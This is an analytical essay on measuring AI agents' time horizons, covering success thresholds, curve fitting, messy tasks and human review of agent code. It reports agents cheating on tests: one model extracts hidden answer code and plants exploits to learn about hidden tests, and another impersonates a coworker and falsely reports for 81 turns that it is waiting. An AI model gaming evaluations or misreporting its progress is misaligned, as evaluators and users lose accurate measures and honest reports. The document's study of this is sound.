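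### Steps a task requires and steps a run takes

A run may also be long only because the agent keeps making mistakes. Wang and colleagues distinguish the required horizon, the number of operations a task needs, from the realized horizon, the number a run actually takes. An agent that fails repeatedly can take 80 operations on a task that needs 20.

An estimate of accuracy per step depends on whether it counts the operations a task needs or the operations the agent takes. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that need 20 operations, but typically takes 80. Sinha and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of 96.6% per operation for 20 operations and 99.1% for 80. The apparent error rate is a quarter as high in the second case, only because 60 of the 80 operations were unnecessary. Human completion time, which METR uses to measure task length, avoids this problem because it doesn't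 include the agent's detours, though it does include those of the human baseliners.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent at a simulated company had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions, while a competent worker would have needed only a handful.

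They also examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents to find where the fatal error began. In the larger of their two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the error typically began 18% of the way through. Across all 95, they classed 42% of the original errors as wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% as invented facts or results. In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would have led it to repeat the error.

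These findings suggest that planning matters more than the puzzle experiments indicate. Still, a wrong decision may not be a failure to look ahead. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in nearly 90% of those runs no agent acted on it. Many of them might have succeeded if the agents had made better use of that evidence, even without planning further ahead.

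The study has serious limits. A language model, Claude, did all the classifying, and the researchers have not yet checked how often people would agree with it. Claude's choice of the original error was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had one. The sample contains only failed runs, mostly from question-answering tasks, so it can't show how often the same kinds of error occur in runs that succeed.

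### METR's count of failures

Kwa and colleagues did a smaller count of this kind for METR's own tasks, sorting a sample of 31 failed GPT-4 runs and 32 failed o1 runs into five groups. The last two columns of the table convert these counts into failures per 100 attempts, using invented failure rates of 80% for GPT-4 and 50% for o1.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4, sampled failures | o1, sampled failures | GPT-4, per 100 attempts | o1, per 100 attempts |
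|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 | 15 | 11 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 | 31 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The fall in repeated actions from 12 to 2 is too large to dismiss as luck, since a gap this wide would appear in only about 0.2% of samples if both models had the same underlying share of such failures. In the invented example, the fall also accounts for 28 of the 30 attempts by which o1 improves. The fall supports METR's claim that adapting better to mistakes contributed to longer time horizons.

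METR also credits greater reliability, logical reasoning and tool use, but the table provides much less support for these. Reliability isn't one of its categories, and tool choice shares a category with planning. Wrong reasoning causes about the same share of failures in both models. It may still have become rarer per attempt, as in the example, but that depends on how often each model fails, and o1's sampled failures came from harder tasks. For these abilities, METR relies mainly on its researchers' impressions from reading the runs.

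The count also can't rule out better planning. With 6 planning failures out of 32, the true share for o1 could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 35%. Of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 33 involved repeated steps, and 17 of those began with a wrong decision. If METR's repeated actions often started the same way, some of o1's improvement could come from choosing better initial approaches.

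The time horizon rose from about four minutes to 40 between these two models, so the comparison also covers only 3.3 of the nearly 15 doublings from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview. Over that range, the count supports METR's explanation, mainly the part about recovery from mistakes, but it provides no evidence about what raised time horizons from 40 minutes to 16 hours.

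## How the choice of success threshold changes the result

METR's fit gives each model a slope as well as a 50% time horizon, and the slope offers another clue to why agents fail. It also determines how much the time horizon shrinks when someone wants a higher success rate. On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. Setting the success rate to p and solving for the task length gives the horizon at that success threshold:

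t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h, the 50% horizon. At p = 0.8, the bracket equals 0.25, so with a slope of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a flatter curve, the fraction is smaller.

Kwa and colleagues measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of 1.01. On TH1.1, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%, a ratio of roughly 0.10 and a slope of 0.60. The table lists horizons calculated from both curves at other thresholds.

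| Success threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 h 50 min | 123 h |
| 50% | 59 min | 12 h |
| 80% | 15 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 18 min |
| 99% | 38 s | 19 s |

Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 32 times as long as its predecessor's at the 20% threshold, 12 times at 50%, and less than five times at 80%, but only half as long at 99%. Its horizons of 123 hours at 20% and 19 seconds at 99% both come from extrapolating a two-parameter curve to where the data hardly constrain it. TH1.1, for example, has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The 99% result therefore doesn't show that the newer model is less reliable on half-minute tasks.

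### Why Claude Opus 4.6's curve is so flat

If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. A logistic curve gives the same ratio when its slope is about 1.22. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours should then have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times the 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons comes from failures on very short tasks. METR fits the logistic curve that makes the observed results most probable, and such a curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks. If an agent fails one of ten attempts at them, that result is 39 times as probable under a curve that predicts 90% success there as under one that predicts 99.9%. A few such failures can therefore change the fit a great deal. Because the curve has only two parameters, it can fit them only by becoming flatter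 overall, which moves the 80% crossing to a shorter task length and the 50% crossing to a longer one.

When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to about 0.23, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. METR thinks Claude Opus 4.6 was more sensitive because it was closest to the limit of the task suite, where there are few failures on long tasks to constrain the long-task end of the fitted curve.

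Results on long tasks can also distort the 80% horizon. One of the original study's main authors warns on METR's site that getting better at tasks near an agent's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon. For the invented agent in the worked example, four successes on the 16-hour task raise the 50% horizon from about two hours to about seven but lower the 80% horizon from 36 minutes to 34, although the agent does no worse on any task.

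A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. The penalty generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from before the correction, so its true curve is probably a little steeper than the table shows.

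### Other curves for the same data

In March 2026 METR fitted eleven alternative curves to the same results. Some give a higher probability to occasional failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the simplest task has a small predicted chance of failure. Another replaces the logistic function with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly. Two of the fits minimise squared errors, which reduces the influence of results that are nearly impossible under the curve. Four others use no fixed formula, and the simplest averages the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

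For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Most methods lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon. The estimates for other models changed less. The table gives approximate values for four of the curves, back-calculated from METR's noise-adjusted results.

| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
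|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with its own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 0.11 |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 0.10 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.19 |

In METR's test on held-out task families, the logistic curve with a single slope of about 0.84 for all models predicted best on both measures of error. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

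Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on twelve measures of predictive accuracy, with the common slope beating separate slopes on all but one. Some of these measures test the horizon at a particular threshold. At 80%, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the predicted horizon and 0.2 points for a success on a longer task, so overestimating the horizon is penalized more heavily than underestimating it. Replacing the straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve, shared by all models, improved the scores at both 50% and 80%. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

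If all models share a slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon and adds no information about the model. Claude Opus 4.6's low ratio would then mostly reflect noise and a few failures on easy tasks. The 228 tasks seem too few to tell the models' slopes apart, though good predictions don't prove that the slopes are equal.

To avoid choosing a threshold, Nguyen and Fithian also suggest fixing a task length and plotting each model's chance of success at that length against its release date. By METR's separate curves, for example, the chance of success on a four-hour task rose from 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Opus 4.6. This rise is less striking than a twelvefold increase in the time horizon, but easier to use when deciding whether to give an agent a four-hour job.

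### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and a wrong result is harmless and takes five minutes to spot. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time still saves a little work. If instead nobody can spot the error and it eventually causes 50 hours of repairs, the agent has to succeed more than 98% of the time to be worth using, ignoring the cost of running the agent and the mistakes a person would make. A METR author also puts the requirement at 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify.

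For such tasks the 99% horizon would be more useful than the 50% horizon, but METR can't estimate it with the present suite. The author thinks it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. TH1.1 has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. The tasks also need to vary because an agent's rare failures may come from unusual situations that a uniform set wouldn't include.

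The scoring would also have to be almost flawless, with errors in well under 1% of tasks. If 2% of the tasks in every band were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

Without such data, a 99% horizon depends mainly on the assumed curve. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the three formulas compared earlier give 99% horizons ranging from 6 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds.

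### The same growth rate at different levels

METR finds very similar trends in 50% and 80% horizons, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. This must happen if all models have the same logistic slope, because each horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. If the doubling time is constant, each also trails the 50% horizon by a fixed delay. With the common slope of 0.84, the 80% horizon is 2.4 doublings behind, or about ten months at one doubling every 131 days. The 99% horizon would be almost three years behind, if the logistic curve held that far.

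People who compare figures at different thresholds can therefore reach badly wrong conclusions. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong reported METR's new time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter, β-redex, compared the 80% figure with the forecast *AI 2027*, in which one projected curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was short of that by a factor of nearly ten. Anyone who mistakenly used the 50% figure would have thought GPT-5 was less than one doubling short.

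The threshold can also change how large a single advance looks. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is roughly 16 hours, only a third longer than Claude Opus 4.6's. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, its 80% horizon is about four hours, more than three times as long as Opus 4.6's. The 80% comparison deserves more weight because four hours is well within the range of TH1.1's tasks, while 16 hours is at the edge of what METR considers reliable. The two thresholds can therefore show similar long-run trends but quite different gains from one model to the next.

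### What counts as a success

The rule for scoring a run can matter more than the threshold. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another case, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

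Counting such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a larger ratio than the one between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons. At one doubling every 131 days, a 24-fold increase would take about 20 months.

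None of the three rules solves the problem. Counting a run with cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating a strong model's horizon. The prompts and task wording may also affect how often a model cheats.

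METR does not consider any of the figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best models of the time, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

Cheating also makes it harder to infer how far ahead a model plans. A model that plants an exploit in an early submission so that it can use what it learns in a later one may be planning several steps ahead, but METR's standard rule counts that run as a failure, the same as a run in which the model gave up after a minute.

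### What the slope says about planning

In principle, different causes of failure should produce curves of different steepness. Suppose an agent can look ahead only a fixed distance but makes no other mistakes, and every task requires it to foresee the same share of the work. It would complete every task up to some length and none longer, so its 80% and 50% horizons would be equal. If its failures instead came from chance errors at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. This ratio falls further if tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. It is about 0.12 for the invented agent that faced equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard rate.

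The measured ratios can be compared with these predictions. The slopes in the table follow from the two horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | 4 h | 0.25 | 1.0 |

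The five rows don't establish that curves flatten as models improve. The first four fit that pattern, but Claude Mythos Preview doesn't, and its 50% horizon is uncertain. All five ratios are far below 1, which doesn't fit a fixed lookahead limit that cuts off every task at the same length. They are also all below 0.32, as expected from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated runs often agree, which also suggests such a mixture.

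Noise in the human completion times also flattens the curves, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. After METR's rough correction for this noise, Claude Opus 4.6's ratio is between 0.17 and 0.20 across the four curves in the earlier table.

The gentle slope also seems to appear outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks. In March 2026, they succeeded on 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October, the rates were 46% and 35%. Comparing the odds in the two bands gives a slope of about 1.0 for March and 0.66 for October, both within the range of METR's values. These slopes are rough because they rely on only two bands, and the mix of tasks may have changed between March and October.

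Limited lookahead could still be a common cause of failure, because tasks of the same length can require very different amounts of it. A treasure hunter who follows clues for eight hours needs to think five minutes ahead, while one who has to make a tank of fuel last needs to think about the whole eight hours. Even if an agent failed only when a task required more lookahead than it had, its average success rate would decline gradually as tasks got longer.

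If the foresight required by equally long tasks follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 0.19 means that about two-thirds of those tasks fall within a factor of seven of the typical requirement. That much variation is quite plausible, since the two treasure hunts differ by a factor of 96.

Halving an agent's hazard rate on every task moves its whole curve to tasks twice as long without changing the curve's shape, and so does doubling the imaginary agent's lookahead limit. The good fit of one slope to all models therefore doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either.

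A more informative analysis would give each task its own slope, describing how sharply success on that task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. METR lists this as a reasonable change it hasn't yet made. A task that requires a definite amount of foresight should have a steep slope, since agents would nearly always fail below that requirement and succeed above it. Tasks that agents fail through random slips should have shallower slopes. But a steep slope wouldn't prove that foresight was the obstacle, because a task that depends on knowing one obscure fact would also have one.

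## Clean benchmark tasks and messy real work

Two tasks that each take a person four hours can differ in more than the foresight they require. One may come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, while the other may have a vague goal, a live system that a careless command would break, and a manager who can't say in advance what a good result would look like. METR would call the second task messier, meaning that it has more of the features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out. Some of these features, such as irreversible mistakes, seem to require lookahead that cleaner tasks rarely need.

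### Sixteen features of messy work

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 messiness factors and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every factor it had. The table applies the list, in plainer words, to two invented tasks. In the clean task, a programmer writes a script that converts customer records from one file format to another, with example files to check it against. In the messy task, an engineer has a month to cut a busy online shop's hosting bill by a third without hurting sales.

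| Factor | File conversion | Hosting bill | Reason for the hosting bill's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes from real life | 0 | 1 | The shop's owner needs the savings |
| A resource is limited | 0 | 1 | The engineer has a small budget for trials |
| The environment is hard to reset | 0 | 1 | The shop stays open throughout |
| Some mistakes are irreversible | 0 | 1 | A deleted order history may be gone for good |
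| The environment changes by itself | 0 | 1 | Traffic rises and falls |
| Effects are hard to attribute | 0 | 1 | Sales may drop because of the weather |
| A program alone can't score the result | 0 | 1 | The owner judges it |
| The solution must generalise in unstated ways | 1 | 1 | It has to survive the Christmas rush |
| The scoring rule is not explicit | 0 | 1 | Nobody has defined "hurting sales" |
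| Others exploit weak moves | 0 | 0 | The engineer has no opponent |
| The task supplies no means of checking | 0 | 1 | No test can confirm that a change is safe |
| The work needs real-time coordination | 0 | 1 | Colleagues are changing the same servers |
| The agent must modify itself | 0 | 0 | Its present tools are enough |
| The agent must improve itself | 0 | 0 | Its present skills are enough |
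| The agent must seek out information | 0 | 1 | Only colleagues know what some servers do |
| The situation is novel | 0 | 0 | Many shops have done this before |
| Total | 1 | 12 | |

Another rater might score a row or two differently, but the two tasks would still be far apart.

The tasks in METR's original suite are closer to the file conversion. They scored 3.2 out of 16 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin quotes METR's own account of what the suite leaves out. A program scores every task, which restricts the format of the answer and reduces the need for value judgments, and no task involves dealing with other autonomous agents. (Five tasks do ask for code that can withstand an adversary.)

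Messier tasks were harder for AI even when they took people no longer. After accounting for task length, Kwa and colleagues found that each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. One more factor would lower a 50% success rate to 42%. On a logistic curve with METR's common slope of 0.84, making the task about one and a half times as long would have the same effect. Four more factors would have the same effect as making it about six times as long.

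The estimate can't hold for very messy tasks. Going from the suite's average of 3.2 messiness factors to the hosting bill's 12 would lower an agent's success rate by 71 percentage points, and most agents' success rates were below 71% to start with. The finding is also only a correlation. People who write messy tasks may make them harder in other ways, and human completion times are probably less reliable when it's unclear what counts as finished.

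Agents improved on the messier tasks at a similar rate, though from a lower level, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. If the gap stays the same, messiness only delays progress. A sixfold difference in task length is about 2.6 doublings, which is a delay of nearly a year if task length doubles every 131 days.

Whether messiness causes a fixed delay or a slower trend matters a lot for forecasts. In Kwa and colleagues' simplest extrapolation, agents reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A fixed delay would shift those dates by about a year for tasks with four more messiness factors, while under a slower trend the delay would keep growing. Kwa and colleagues say their checks don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work software engineers do in their jobs. Their subset of messier tasks can't settle the question, because even the messiest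 task in it had only half the listed factors.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

METR has since studied one of these factors, automatic scoring, more closely. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the relevant tests about 38% of the time. People then reviewed the code and found none of it ready to merge into the project's shared code. Even code that worked might lack documentation or tests of its own, break the project's formatting rules, or be hard to read.

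METR estimated that the passing code needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. A developer who started from the model's code could therefore save up to two-thirds of that time, minus the time spent reading and understanding the code. Neither the 38% success rate under automatic tests nor the 0% under human review measures this saving. With only 18 tasks, the true share of mergeable code could be somewhat above zero.

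In a larger METR study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents that dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rejected solutions didn't do the job or broke other code, and others were rejected only for their quality.

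Maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written solutions they reviewed, even though the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore measured the agents against this rate, so that an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. The agents' rejection rate of about half includes this adjustment. METR doesn't present it as a basic limit on what the agents can do, because a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise, and the agents didn't.

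The effect on a time horizon depends on which solutions the maintainers reject. If an agent has a two-hour horizon by automatic tests, and maintainers reject half of its passing solutions at every task length, they would accept its work on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Acceptance would not rise above half even on the shortest tasks, so the agent would have no 50% horizon. Maintainers probably find less fault with a one-line repair than with a new feature, in which case the agent would still have a horizon under human review, but a much shorter one.

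These studies have an advantage over the messiness scores because they judge the same code by two standards. The agent's planning and mistakes are the same under both, so the gap between the two scores comes from what the tests don't check.

Some of that concerns the future, since untidy code mainly causes trouble for whoever has to change it later. But an agent can avoid causing that trouble without imagining it, by following the project's conventions and copying the style of the surrounding files. It often doesn't know what these particular maintainers want, or lacks the taste to write code they would like.

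### Tasks that call for judgment

A good result can be even harder to define outside software. Lee notes that people at work are sometimes unsure which task needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Tests of judgment are meant to cover such work.

Newsroom America describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful, though secondary accounts differ on this. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

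A count of zero useful evaluations would be most informative if METR's staff found a good share of human designs useful. Experts can be hard to please, as the 68% approval rate for accepted human code shows. The philosophy task does include a comparison with people, but the result depends on who scores the arguments, and philosophers often disagree about what score an argument deserves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

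One explanation for the weakness is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. If this is right, agents should do badly on tasks that are hard to check, even when they are short and need little foresight.

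Looking further ahead would hardly help a model score an argument, because the model only reads a text and gives it a number. It has no sequence of actions to plan and no resource to save for later. Foresight matters more in designing an evaluation, where a good designer foresees how a model might cheat, or how soon the best models will solve every problem. A model that designs a poor evaluation may lack foresight, taste, or knowledge of what METR already has.

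### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI's data come from tasks that arose in its own research. By October 2026, its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both rates were at least double those in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
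| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT. Inference and serving code runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Rates are also uneven across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

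The tasks in the table differ in several ways at once, so they don't form a simple scale from clean to messy. Monitoring a training run means watching a few known measurements and reporting anything unusual. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and a mistake in it may affect many users. The tasks may also differ in length, and researchers may ask for more in one kind of work than in another.

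The rise between March and October has a similar problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate may explain part of it. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving code tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents more, which would hide some of the progress.

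The success rates and human times are OpenAI's own estimates. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that someone has to check before scaling it up.

Agents can still be very useful at these success rates. A researcher who gives four agents a separate three-hour task each can expect just under two of them to finish. About two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak. In an internal poll, 27 out of 28 said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll was small and concerned help under a researcher's direction, so it doesn't conflict with a low rate of unaided success.

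### Naam's reading of the same data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

OpenAI's headline figures are compatible with Naam's estimate. We can fit a logistic curve to each month's two success rates, which were 23% and 13% in March, if we take 2 hours 50 minutes as the typical task length in the shorter band and twice that in the longer one.

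| | March | October | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's suite. This suggests rapid progress on real research. At 80%, however, agents can barely be trusted with 15 minutes of work, and the horizon would take about 19 months to double. Naam also finds slow growth at 80% from June to October, using OpenAI's monthly series.

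The 80% row is much less certain because it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If October's rate in the longer band were 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 or 10 minutes, while the 50% horizon would change by only a few minutes. With METR's common slope of 0.84 for both months, the 80% horizon rises from 7 minutes to 29, a fourfold increase. The match between the table's 16 minutes and Naam's is partly luck, since only he adjusted the success rates.

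Naam then compares his estimates with the 80% horizons expected on METR's suite. He derives the expected horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. For OpenAI, the expected horizon is nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as the one he finds. For Google, it is 41 times as long. By his account, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are too high by a factor of more than 100.

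The highest 80% horizon METR has measured is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is well short of nine hours but still 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own repositories, so if OpenAI's time estimates are for its own staff, that difference alone could explain the gap, without any effect from messiness. OpenAI's October models were probably better than Claude Mythos Preview, though, so the real gap may be closer to Naam's factor of 33. Even then, dividing by the difference between contractors and maintainers would leave a factor of only about 2 to 7 for messiness and everything else.

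Naam is right that the length of benchmark tasks is a poor guide to what agents can do unaided inside a company. He also makes a stronger claim, that the gap between the two is growing rapidly. This claim depends on an extrapolated benchmark figure and on an 80% horizon that OpenAI's longer bands hardly constrain. The changing mix of tasks also weakens both his and OpenAI's comparisons over time.

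A low rate of unaided success also doesn't show that agents contribute little to research. Naam reports that METR estimates Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. He contrasts this with an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

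### Which messy features call for lookahead

Agents do worse on messy work, but only some kinds of mess are difficult because they require foresight. The table sorts the main ones.

| Feature | How lookahead helps | What else helps | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible steps | Foreseeing damage before it happens | Making fewer slips | Very few METR tasks punish mistakes |
| Scarce resources | Saving some for later | A good rule of thumb | Few METR tasks have them |
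| Slow feedback | Predicting a result instead of waiting for it | Experience of similar cases | Impressions from failed runs |
| Other agents | Anticipating their replies | Asking them | Missing from METR's original suite |
| Missing context | Little | Documents and questions | Contractors compared with maintainers |
| Taste | Little | Practice and criticism | Human review and judgment tasks |

The messiness score doesn't separate these features. Of the hosting bill task's 12 points, six come from factors where lookahead should help, such as the small budget and the risk of permanently deleting data. The other six come from factors that concern context or taste, such as the undefined scoring rule and the facts that only colleagues know. METR's method would rate two tasks as equally messy if one scored 6 from the lookahead factors alone and the other scored 6 from context and taste.

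The average loss of 8 percentage points per factor depends most on the factors that occur most often in the suite. Few of the tasks have scarce resources and very few penalize mistakes, so the features that most need foresight probably have little effect on the estimate. An agent might lose 2 points or 20 when a mistake becomes irreversible, and either would be compatible with METR's average.

Kwa and colleagues came a little closer to separating the features when they read through failed runs. They noticed that agents struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback and when the agents had to find relevant information themselves. Lookahead could help with poor feedback, because an agent that predicts the result of an action depends less on seeing it. Seeking information, though, depends mostly on noticing what one doesn't know. These are only impressions from failed runs by GPT-4 and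 o1, and Kwa and colleagues don't say how much each difficulty lowered the success rate.

We can learn even less about lookahead from OpenAI's data, because people usually do the planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes how the company sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents took on more work across these phases between January and August 2026, but they still rarely did high-level planning. That might be because they plan badly, or because researchers prefer to choose their own directions. Either way, most of the measured successes and failures came after a person had decided what to do.

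The evidence therefore isolates the effects of taste and context far better than the effect of planning ahead. METR's code reviews hold the agent's actions fixed and change only the standard for judging them, and the philosophy task needs hardly any foresight. These studies include no comparable test of irreversible steps, scarce resources or other agents.

One could test the effect of irreversibility by giving an agent the same database repair with and without a way to undo its commands. A lower success rate without undo wouldn't prove poor foresight, though, because ordinary slips would also cause failure. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when it can undo commands, and in a fifth of those successes it has to reverse a mistyped command. Without undo, its success rate drops to 72%, even if it foresees every consequence of the commands it means to type.

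Giving the agent an expert's plan, as in the controlled tests of execution, would help distinguish the two causes. If the agent's success rate stays near 72%, slips are probably the main problem. If the rate rises most of the way back to 90%, and the plan contained no facts that the agent lacked, the agent was probably failing to foresee the consequences of its choices.

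## How time horizons differ between domains

Almost every time horizon described so far comes from software, machine learning or cybersecurity. If a longer horizon reflected greater general foresight, it should carry over to other kinds of work. In July 2025 METR applied its method to science questions, mathematics contests, computer use, driving and video, and found that horizons in some fields were up to about 100 times shorter than in others.

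### Horizons from existing benchmarks

METR ran almost no new experiments for this study. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. Few of them included timed human attempts like METR's own, so its researchers estimated task lengths from whatever information they could find.

| Field | Benchmark | Source of the human times |
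|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times |
| Contest mathematics | MATH | A METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
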